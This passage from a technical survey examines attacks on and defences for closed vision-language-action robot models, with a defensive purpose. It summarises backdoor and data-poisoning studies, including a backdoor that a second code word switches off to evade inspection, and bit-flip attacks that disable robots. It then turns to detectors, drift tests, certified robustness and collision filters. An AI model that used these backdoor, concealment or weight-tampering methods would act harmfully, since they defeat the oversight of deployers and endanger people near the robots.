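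This attacker controlled the training as well as the data, whereas a contractor who supplies demonstrations to a hosted service controls only those demonstrations. GoBA, an older attack in the same study, is closer to the contractor's situation because it only mixes bad demonstrations into ordinary training. Its results indicate that a contractor could make a robot fail at its task much more easily than make it carry out the attacker's goal. At 1% poisoning, averaged over four models in simulation, GoBA achieved the attacker's goal in 13% of attempts. The robot failed at its own task in 80% of attempts, compared with 13% for clean models with the same object in view.

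A deployer can inspect the demonstrations they upload, but not the provider's own training data. These attacks leave the instruction unchanged while the recorded arm does something else, which a person watching the video should notice. At 30 seconds each, the 808 demonstrations for the four real tasks would take about seven hours to watch.

### Why acceptance tests miss it

An acceptance test measures how often the robot succeeds in ordinary scenes, and a backdoored model is built to do well there. If a trigger object turns up in a share $q$ of scenes, $n$ independent trials all miss it with probability

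$$(1-q)^n.$$

If an object is present in one scene in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in 500 trials. If it appears once, it causes a single failed attempt, which looks no different from the 25 or so failures that a model with a 95% success rate produces anyway.

A deployer can instead test candidate triggers. For example, they could place 1,000 different objects in view, one per attempt. A model that normally fails 5% of the time would fail with about 50 of them by chance, and repeating the failed attempts would soon reveal any object that nearly always causes failure. Pasting pictures of the objects into recorded images and comparing the actions the model returns would be quicker. But the list may omit the trigger object, and some backdoors need more than an object to activate.

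Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built a backdoor that needs altered joint readings, a faint pattern in the image and a code word in the instruction. With all three present, SmolVLA's first action matched the attacker's choice on 63% to 71% of recorded images. A second code word switched the attack off even with the other triggers present, so an attacker could hide the backdoor during an inspection. But they poisoned 20% of the demonstrations and haven't yet run the poisoned model on a real robot. An attacker would also have trouble activating the backdoor if the deployer's software reads the joints itself and sends only approved instructions.

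### Looking for a backdoor with queries

Researchers first developed query-only backdoor detectors for image classifiers. STRIP alters a suspicious image in several ways and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since a strong trigger can override everything else in the picture. For a model $f$ that returns continuous actions, a natural equivalent is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(\tilde x_1),\dots,f(\tilde x_n)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(\tilde c_1),\dots,f(\tilde c_n)\big]},$$

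where $\tilde x_i$ are altered copies of the suspicious image and $\tilde c_i$ altered copies of a clean one. A value far below 1 means that the action stays suspiciously fixed.

Syeda and Elmahallawy used a variance ratio in their version of STRIP. It detected one of the twelve combinations they report, which cover six attacks with two datasets each. In six of the eleven misses, the ratio was above 3, so altering the image apparently changed the actions more than usual. Flagging high ratios as well as low ones might have caught some of these, but nobody has tested that.

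Two other checks caught more attacks on SmolVLA but are harder for a deployer to use. The first replays an input containing the trigger and checks whether the attacker's chosen action appears again, so the deployer must know both the trigger and the action. The second compares the distribution of actions with and without the trigger. A deployer could instead compare recent actions with those from earlier runs, but a new task would also shift the distribution.

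*TMT* (2026) explains why the classifier detectors transfer badly. A backdoored classifier usually gives one fixed wrong label, whereas a backdoored robot may need a different action at every step to reach the attacker's goal. The study tested ten existing detectors on poisoned versions of OpenVLA-OFT. One was TeCo, another classifier method, which compares how much of each kind of corruption it takes to change the output. Another was RND, which in this study learns normal readings of the robot's state and flags unusual ones. The DropVLA attack makes the gripper open at the wrong moment.

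In each cell below, the first figure is for tasks the detector had not seen, and the second is for a detector fitted on clean runs of every task.

| Detector | What it reads | BadVLA runs caught | GoBA runs caught | DropVLA runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Actions on altered images | 22.6% / 30.0% | 4.0% / 80.4% | 0.8% / 22.5% | 0–2% / 3–4% |
| TeCo | Actions on corrupted images | 0.6% / 14.6% | 5.7% / 68.0% | 6.0% / 63.1% | 1–8% / 41–64% |
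| RND | Robot state | 1.4% / 99.2% | 0.6% / 85.8% | 16.8% / 60.0% | 9–37% / 3–4% |
| TrustVLA | Hidden states | 100% / 100% | 18.0% / 18.6% | 0.4% / 10.0% | 0–51% / 0–22% |
| TMT | Hidden states | 100% / 100% | 83.4% / 95.4% | 73.6% / 100% | 0–9% / 1–2% |

The black-box methods do much better when the deployer has clean recordings of every task. STRIP's 4% against GoBA on new tasks is mostly due to the threshold. Its scores separated triggered runs from clean ones well (AUROC 0.94), but a threshold set on three tasks didn't suit the other seven. A robot with a short, fixed list of tasks could use a separate threshold for each.

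RND did surprisingly well for a method that needs nothing from the model. On a real arm running π0.5, it detected every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm, but it failed on new tasks in simulation. Its alarms also tend to come late. On known simulated tasks, the first came 11 to 26 model calls after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot may have finished the wrong action.

STRIP and TeCo need several model calls per image, and *TMT* left them out of its real-robot test because they were too slow. A deployer could still run them overnight on the day's recordings. Region-by-region editing, which BYOVLA uses against clutter, might also reveal a trigger object, because removing the object should change the robot's actions sharply. This method has been tried on VLAs, but not against backdoors.

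Access to a model's internals helps detect some attacks more than others. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses such access, detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. The same method caught few GoBA runs in the *TMT* comparison. GoBA moves the arm smoothly towards the wrong object, whereas BadVLA and INFUSE disrupt the task.

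A deployer who finds a trigger may be able to remove its effect with further training. *TMT* reports that the success rate with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to 92–96% after the model was trained to repeat its normal actions on paired images with and without the trigger. That training uses only images, instructions and actions, so a hosted service could in principle run it on uploaded demonstrations.

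### Altered weights on the server

Weights can also change after training. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a computer's memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked how many flipped bits it takes to disable a robot whose weights are stored as 8-bit integers. Each weight $w$ equals an integer $q$ times a scale $s$. Flipping a bit turns $q$ into $q'$ and changes the attacker's objective $L$ by roughly

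$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,(q'-q)\,s.$$

The attacker computes how much damage flipping each bit would do, then flips the most damaging ones. Three such flips reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO's layout tasks from 88% to zero, while 300 random flips did no clear harm. The flow-matching models needed more flips, about 100 for π0 and 300 for π0.5.

Controlling a real robot arm that had to place a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with its normal weights, 0 of 20 with 100 chosen weights altered, and 16 of 20 with 100 random weights altered. The researchers wrote the altered values directly into the model, so the experiment shows what such corruption would do, but not that an attacker could deliver it through a provider's memory. The attacker also needs to know the weights, which makes it much harder for an outsider to attack a closed model.

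This kind of damage is at least visible, because the robot fails at its ordinary work. Gao and colleagues also tried to make the robot fail only when a trigger was present, but it failed without the trigger too. *FlipVLA* (2026) has since presented an attack that plants backdoors in VLAs using only bit flips.

Checksums would detect altered weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of a 7-billion-parameter model would add about 0.9 GB and take time to verify. Protecting 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights kept its success rate at 60% after 100 bit flips aimed at the other weights, but protecting 14% of the part of π0 that generates actions didn't help. Only whoever runs the model can make these checks. A tester of Gemini Robotics On-Device can compute a checksum of the downloaded file, though this wouldn't reveal a bit that flips after the model has loaded.

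### Detecting a changed model

A provider's update is a much more likely cause of changed behaviour than poisoning. Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its interface rapidly, and the workflow it describes has no step for choosing a version. A deployer can watch for changes by sending the same stored sets of images, instructions and joint readings every day. Because the model's actions are partly random, the deployer has to compare distributions of actions rather than single actions.

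*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to detect unannounced changes in language-model services. An auditor draws outputs from a trusted reference and from the service, and tests whether both come from the same distribution. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test counts the positions at which two texts differ and needs no access to probabilities. *DiFR* also describes a test that ranks the service's output among the probabilities of a locally run reference model, which a deployer of a closed model doesn't have. *DiFR*'s own approach relies on a shared random seed, which the closed robot services don't document.

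No study appears to have applied these tests to robot actions, but the first one adapts readily. The deployer's reference is a set of chunks recorded during acceptance testing. For one probe, let $A$ and $A'$ be chunks from that set and $B$ and $B'$ chunks returned today. The test statistic is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(A,A')] + \mathbb{E}[k(B,B')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(A,B)],$$

where $k$ measures how similar two chunks are. If nothing has changed, the three averages agree and the result is close to zero. Counting differing positions works for models that output action tokens. Two chunks from a flow-matching model differ slightly at every position, so $k$ should depend on distance instead:

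$$k(A,B) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2h^2}\sum_{t,j}\frac{(A_{tj}-B_{tj})^2}{s_j^2}\Big).$$

Here $t$ runs over the steps of the chunk and $j$ over the joints. Dividing by each joint's usual spread $s_j$ stops one joint from dominating, and $h$ can be the typical distance between two reference chunks.

To decide whether a value is too large, the deployer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" within each probe, recomputes the average over all probes, and repeats this 999 times. The real value would exceed all the shuffled ones by chance about once in a thousand tests, or once in nearly three years of daily testing.

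A daily test of 50 probes, with 20 chunks each, takes 1,000 calls, or 17 minutes at one call per second. If the gripper's final position has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres between samples, a simple comparison of averages at the same false-alarm rate would detect a shift of about 7 millimetres on one probe 90% of the time. If all 50 probes shift the same way, it would detect a shift of about 1 millimetre. The weight changes chosen in Gao and colleagues' study should be easy to detect, since three flips moved OpenVLA's actions by 0.105 per step, compared with a typical action size of 0.169.

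A test this sensitive may also react to harmless changes, such as a move to different hardware. The deployer should compare batches recorded on different days of the acceptance period. If a difference appears later, the deployer should convert it into millimetres at the gripper before stopping the robot. An alarm doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, so the deployer needs new trials to find out. The test also can't detect a backdoor that was already present when the deployer recorded the reference.

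Version pinning, where the provider keeps serving the same model until the deployer agrees to switch, would make most of these alarms unnecessary. Signed attestation would let the deployer check that the version hasn't changed. Trusted hardware on the server computes and signs a checksum of the loaded weights, and the deployer compares it with the checksum of the version they tested. The provider would have to offer both pinning and attestation, presumably by contract. A matching checksum shows only that the weights are the same as before, so a model poisoned in training would still pass.

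## Proofs that a model's output is stable under attack

An experiment can show that a defence withstood the attacks the researchers tried, but a later attacker may find one that defeats it. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated set, such as any patch up to a given size, can alter the output by more than a stated amount. Many certification methods trace the possible inputs through the network layer by layer, which requires the weights and becomes infeasible for large models. Two kinds of method need only queries to the model. One adds random noise to many copies of the image and aggregates the outputs, and the other masks different parts of the image and compares the outputs.

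### Adding noise and counting votes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the central result for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed set. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of $x$:

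$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian, drawn separately for each pixel value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ returns the most common label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every altered image $x+\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R$, where

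$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)\approx 1.96$. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The vote shares therefore can't change much, whatever $f$ is. The theorem also holds if $f$ is random, as a closed VLA usually is.

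Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per image. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$. This radius is 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. More noise increases the radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the method certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

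These radii are far too small for a printed patch. A radius of 1 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 steps each on a scale of 0 to 255. A patch covering 5% of a 224-by-224 image alters about 7,500 pixel values, and if each changes by half its range, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is about 43. Smoothing certificates therefore cover faint disturbances, such as slight tampering with the image signal, but not the patches that broke OpenVLA.

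### Putting a denoiser in front of a fixed model

Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images, so smoothing one directly gives only weak guarantees. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a denoiser $D$ in front of the classifier and smooths the combination $f(D(x+\varepsilon))$. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any function. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas the image cleaners tested on VLAs have to remove the attack itself.

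They trained the denoiser to restore the image and preserve the classifier's label. Preserving the label normally requires the classifier's gradients, so for a black-box classifier they used gradients from public classifiers instead. With a standard ImageNet classifier, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 rose from 4% to 31%, compared with 33% when they used the classifier's own gradients. The public classifiers were smaller versions of the same design, which probably helped.

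Salman and colleagues also tried the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models. For all four, they certified more images with the denoiser than without it. Their budget limited them to 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images, so at their noise level of 0.25 no certified radius could exceed about 0.38.

Later work improved the denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a public diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without training anything. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the starting step should be the one where the diffusion model's noise level matches $\sigma$. If the model runs every step from there,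 a larger $\sigma$ requires more steps.

Denoisers can also add detail that was not in the original image. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) proposes fine-tuning the classifier only on denoised images without such additions. A deployer with access to hosted fine-tuning could upload denoised copies of their demonstrations, though there appears to be no published test of this on a robot model.

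### Votes for commands, medians for movements

Counting votes works directly for a robot that chooses from a list of commands. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) give "gripper-open" and "base-turn-left-slow" as examples. For free text, a second language model can group answers that have the same meaning. If the second model is wrong with probability $e<0.5$, a measured lower bound $q$ on the vote share becomes $(q-e)/(1-2e)$ in their two-answer setting. The method should suit a planner that chooses which tool to call next, but they tested it only on LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, with harmful prompts.

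A VLA that outputs continuous numbers almost never gives the same answer twice, so there are no votes to count. Averaging the outputs is a poor substitute, because a few extreme values can move the average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the outputs for noisy copies of $x$ falls. For every change with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < r$, the median satisfies

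$$h_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x).$$

For $r=\sigma$, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those are 4 and 7 millimetres for the gripper's sideways movement, no attack smaller than $\sigma$ can push the median movement outside that range. In practice, the defender sorts the outputs and chooses slightly wider limits to allow for sampling error.

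Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for black-box object detectors and certified each coordinate of a detected box separately. Applying it to a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each gives 350 bounds, and ensuring with high confidence that they all hold at once requires wider bounds or more samples. Separate medians can also combine into a motion the model never proposed, much as averaging two good routes around an obstacle can produce a route that hits it.

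### What smoothing costs

If a closed VLA takes 100 milliseconds per query, running 1,000 noisy queries in sequence for one action chunk takes 100 seconds. A one-minute task with one chunk per second would need 100 minutes of queries. If the provider accepts 50 queries at a time without slowing down, each chunk takes two seconds, which is still too slow when each chunk lasts one second.

Seferis and colleagues measured the benefit of running queries in parallel. On four data-centre graphics cards, 50 noisy copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 and 1,000 took 38. The average radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000.

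Full smoothing is therefore better suited to offline checks, and a deployer could certify about 288 recorded images overnight in eight hours. But the certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the one the provider serves. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied smoothing to programs that steer several agents around one another. Smoothing reduced their success rate without an attack to about 65%, so the researchers deployed the unsmoothed version, which the certificate doesn't cover.

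### Covering a patch with masks

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only in one small region. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) exploits this with a set of square masks arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For example, 36 masks of 79 by 79 pixels are enough to cover a 50-by-50 patch anywhere in a 224-by-224 image.

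PatchCleanser chooses a label as follows.

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the masked images. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask to it. If all these two-mask images receive the same label as the one-mask image, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can make this procedure return a wrong label. At least one first mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the labels in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, if a first mask leaves the patch visible, one of the second masks covers it, which exposes a wrong label. If the correct label is in the minority, the first mask that covers the patch passes step 2.

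For patches covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified the correct label for 62.1% of ImageNet images, and the defended classifier labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly. The proof covers attackers who know the defence and the weights. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (2025) reduces this to linear growth, but the defender still has to know the maximum patch size.

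### CertVLA

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) adapts two-mask checking to robot actions. These actions are continuous, and covering part of the scene normally changes them a little, so requiring the masked outputs to match exactly is too strict. CertVLA instead requires the outputs to be close, and learns from clean runs how close they should be.

Let $A_i$ be the action chunk the VLA returns with mask $i$ over the image, and $A_{i,j}$ the chunk with masks $i$ and $j$. The distance between chunks $A$ and $B$ is

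$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{hD}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\sum_{u=1}^{D}\frac{|A_{t,u}-B_{t,u}|}{\eta_u(B_{t,u})},$$

where $h$ is the number of actions the robot executes from the chunk, $D$ is the number of values in each action, and $\eta_u(b)$ is the distance from $b$ to the farther end of that value's permitted range.

Some masks hide an important object and others hide only the edge of the table, so the same distance can be normal for one pair and suspicious for another. For each pair, Lu, Peng and colleagues recorded the distances in clean runs and took the 95th percentile, $Q_{i,j}$, as that pair's normal scale. The position-normalised distance is $z_{i,j}=d(A_{i,j},A_i)/Q_{i,j}$, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

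They set the threshold using a separate group of clean runs. Each run, made up of queries $q$, receives the score

$$S = \max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\, z_{q,i,j},$$

which is the smallest threshold at which every query has at least one first mask consistent with all the second masks. They sort the $n$ scores and choose the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. This is conformal calibration, which ensures that a new clean run fails the check with probability at most $\alpha$, provided it resembles the recorded ones. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, so calibration guarantees only that at least half of clean runs pass. A smaller $\alpha$ would pass more runs but allow larger differences between actions.

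At run time, CertVLA tries the first masks in turn and executes $A_i$ as soon as it finds a first mask $i$ that is consistent with every second mask. One of those second masks must have covered the patch, so the executed action is within the calibrated distance of an action the VLA would output without the patch. If every query in a run passes, this holds for the whole run, even if the patch moves. If no mask passes, CertVLA still executes the most consistent action and marks it as uncertified, though a cautious deployer would stop the robot instead.

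The table gives average success on LIBERO with the defence active. A success counts as certified only if every query in the run passed.

| Model | Success, patch | Certified success, patch | Success, altered texture | Certified success, altered texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
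| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The texture attack, which changes the surface of an object in the scene, remained damaging in the long tasks, where OpenVLA succeeded in 37% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 40%. On a real Piper arm running π0.5, a patch reduced success at a pick-and-place task from 90% to 40%. CertVLA raised it to 60%, with 30% certified, but these figures are very uncertain because each condition had ten trials.

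Lu, Peng and colleagues use "certified" in a weaker sense than PatchCleanser does, where the certified share is a lower bound on accuracy against every permitted patch. They counted the runs that both succeeded and passed the check under the attacks they tried. Another attacker could place the patch where the masks that cover it also hide the target object, and perhaps make every mask fail the check. The proof limits what a certified action can be, but not how often an attacker can prevent certification.

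To run, CertVLA needs only query access to the model, clean runs for calibration, and the permitted range of each action value. The OpenVLA result required fine-tuning, which a deployer could attempt by uploading masked demonstrations to a hosted service. The proof treats the VLA as a fixed function, but without a fixed seed, the patch-free action used for comparison is one random sample of the actions the model might take. The deployer would need to recalibrate after the provider updates the model.

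The number of queries is a much bigger obstacle. With $K$ masks, each new chunk can take up to $1+K+K^2$ queries. One of their tests used 64 masks, which means up to 4,161 queries per chunk, or almost seven minutes if they run one after another at 100 milliseconds each. If the first mask passes, 66 queries are enough, or 6.6 seconds. Calibration has to test every pair, so a single clean run of 30 chunks takes 124,800 queries, or about three and a half hours.

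The deployer also has to choose the largest patch to defend against. One series of tests certified against patches 38 pixels wide, about 3% of a 224-by-224 image, whereas the patches Pang and colleagues built on ancestor models covered 5%. Certifying against larger patches lowered both success and certified success.

### From one action to a whole run

Small permitted errors can add up. If an attack can shift each of 60 successive movements by 5 millimetres in the same direction, the gripper could end up 30 centimetres off course, unless the robot corrects itself along the way. Similarly, if sampling error makes each certificate wrong with probability 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 60 is wrong could be as high as 6%.

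Kumar, Levine and Feizi, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), certify the result of a whole run instead. They add noise to each observation and prove a lower bound on the total reward that holds even if an attacker watches the robot, adapts and changes individual actions. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, this bounds the success rate. The robot needs only one query per step, but the deployer has to record many complete runs with noisy images. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tightens the bound and confirms that too much noise lowers the reward. These bounds cover small pixel changes, so they don't protect against adversarial patches.

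Lu, Peng and colleagues' proof of task success for CertVLA assumes that every run whose actions stay within the calibrated distance completes the task. A deployer can't establish this with queries, because it concerns every possible run. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds how far camera disturbances can change a robot's actions over a run, but its method requires training the policy specially for verification.

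These robot certificates also assume that the instruction is genuine, so they offer no protection against the edits of a few characters that sent π0.5 to the wrong object. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certifying how a complete model follows instructions remains difficult, and that current guarantees mostly cover individual perception components.

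A stable action can still be dangerous. All these methods compare the model's output under attack with its output without the attack. If a VLA would swing the arm into a person's hand on a clean image, a certificate proves only that a patch can't change that motion much. Preventing the collision requires a limit on the motion itself, which a filter between the model and the robot can enforce.

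## Proofs and experiments on filters between the model and the robot

A safety filter checks every action the model proposes and changes or blocks any that would break a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance from people. It needs the proposed action, the robot's position and the positions of nearby objects. The calculation is the same regardless of what proposed the action. A closed model's actions pass through the deployer's software before they reach the motors, so a deployer with only query access can still run a filter.

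For the same reason, the filter keeps working after the provider updates the model. It also limits the harm that an adversarial patch or a backdoor can do, as long as the attack doesn't also mislead the filter's sensors. But the filter can't make the robot succeed at its task, and an attacker who can no longer cause a collision may still be able to stop the robot.

### Control barrier functions

Most collision filters tested on VLAs use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which measures the robot's remaining safety margin in state $x$. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. If the robot must stay at least $d_{min}$ from an obstacle, then $h = d - d_{min}$, where $d$ is its current distance from the obstacle.

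A filter that acted only when $h$ reached zero would be too late, because a fast arm can't stop instantly. The filter instead limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and the gain $\gamma$ sets how late the filter starts to brake. If this condition always holds, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. That is the whole safety proof, and it doesn't mention the model.

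Many actions usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the model wanted. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the robot's motion as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)a$, where $f$ is how the state changes by itself and $g$ is the effect of the action $a$. The filter then solves

$$a_{safe} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\; \tfrac12\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big[f(x)+g(x)\tilde a\big] \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

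This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. If the action is simply the gripper's velocity $v$, and $n$ is the direction from the obstacle to the gripper, the solution is

$$v_{safe} = v + \max\big(0,\; -\gamma h - n\cdot v\big)\,n.$$

The filter removes the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion alone.

Suppose an arm is 0.20 m from a person and the minimum distance is 0.10 m, so $h$ is 0.10 m. With a gain of 2 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 m/s. If the VLA commands 0.50 m/s straight towards the person, the filter cuts this to 0.20 m/s. At 0.15 m the cap is 0.10 m/s, and the arm keeps slowing as it nears the minimum distance.

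This assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the arm at 0.30 m/s, the condition requires the arm to back away at 0.10 m/s. A filter that treated them as stationary would still let the arm approach, and the distance would fall below the minimum after about a quarter of a second.

### Collision filters tested on VLAs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter that finds the obstacle by itself. It works as follows.

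1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector locates that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints give a cloud of points on its surface. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as probable errors and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points, and represents the gripper by a second ellipsoid.
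5. The filter uses the gap between the ellipsoids as $h$, with a gain of 10, and corrects the VLA's action at every control step.

LIBERO's tasks rarely have obstacles in the robot's way, so Hu and colleagues added them to 16 tasks. Their version, SafeLIBERO, consists of 1,600 attempts, with the obstacle either close to the target object or directly in the arm's path. They tested π0.5 both with the gripper's rotation fixed and with its full range of motion.

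| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision, fixed rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task success, fixed rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Attempts without a collision, full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, full motion | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose along with safety because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target. Success fell only on the long tasks with full motion, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Correcting an action took just 0.356 milliseconds. On a real Franka arm, the filter steered around obstacles that the unfiltered π0.5 hit, but Hu and colleagues give no success rates for those trials.

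A filter that corrects one action at a time can make the motion jerky, because a VLA plans its actions as a chunk. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, therefore correct the whole chunk at once. For proposed actions $u_k^{nom}$, their filter chooses new actions $u_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \lVert u_k-u_k^{nom}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k\lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_k \xi_k$$

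subject to

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)h_k - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0.$$

The first term keeps the chunk close to the VLA's proposal, and the second keeps it smooth. The constraint is the same barrier condition in discrete steps, where $\gamma$ is now the share of the margin that the robot may use in one step. The slack $\xi_k$ allows the filter to break the condition at a penalty $\rho$, so the problem always has a solution.

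The slack also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a single action points straight towards the obstacle and the condition requires a correction of size $c$. Minimising $(c-\xi)^2 + \rho\,\xi$ gives $\xi = 0$ only if $c$ is at most $\rho/2$. For larger $c$, the filter corrects the action by only $\rho/2$ and leaves the remaining $c-\rho/2$ uncorrected. A deployer of this design should set $\rho$ high enough to cover the largest correction the robot could need, and stop the robot whenever the slack is above zero.

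Cui and colleagues demonstrated the filter on one real task, in which π0 had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in between. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. They report no rates, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often.

In simulated tests, training alone was a poor substitute for a filter. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations and tested it without the filter around unfamiliar hands holding objects. It collided in 12.7% of attempts after training on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 10.0% after training on 500.

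### Filters that need the model's internals

The VLSA filter has to know which object is the obstacle, because a filter that kept the gripper away from everything would also stop it from picking up its target. Querying a vision-language model at every step would take too long. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead identify the target from the VLA's internal activity. They found one attention head in π0.5 that concentrates on whichever object the robot is about to approach. Their filter exempts that object, treats everything else as an obstacle, and tracks all the objects as they move.

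Park and colleagues compared it in SafeLIBERO with a filter that locates the obstacle once, at the start, using exact positions from the simulator. They also added obstacles that move into the robot's way for 1.5 seconds. The table shows their results averaged over the four task groups. A safe success is an attempt in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Safe success, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
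|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle located once | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Attention-guided | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The filter that located the obstacle only once was nearly useless when the obstacle moved. The attention-guided filter did about equally well whether or not the obstacle moved, and its computation took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per control step.

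A deployer of a closed model can't read the attention head, but most of the benefit with moving obstacles probably comes from tracking them, which needs only cameras. The attention is used only to identify the target, and a deployer may have other ways to do that. If the robot accepts only approved instructions, the deployer can store the target and destination with each one, and switch from the target to the destination when the gripper closes on the object. This is untested, and it would fail if the VLA went for a different object from the one in the instruction. The filter would then treat that object as an obstacle and keep the gripper away from it, which may be better than letting the robot pick it up.

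Providers can also influence actions while the model is still generating them. In a diffusion or flow-matching model, for example, each denoising step can include a small push away from unsafe motions. Only Google DeepMind can run the inference-time guidance in Gemini Robotics 2.5, because customers receive the actions only once they are finished. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, point out that steering a model with cost gradients doesn't guarantee that the final action meets a hard constraint. A deployer therefore still needs their own filter.

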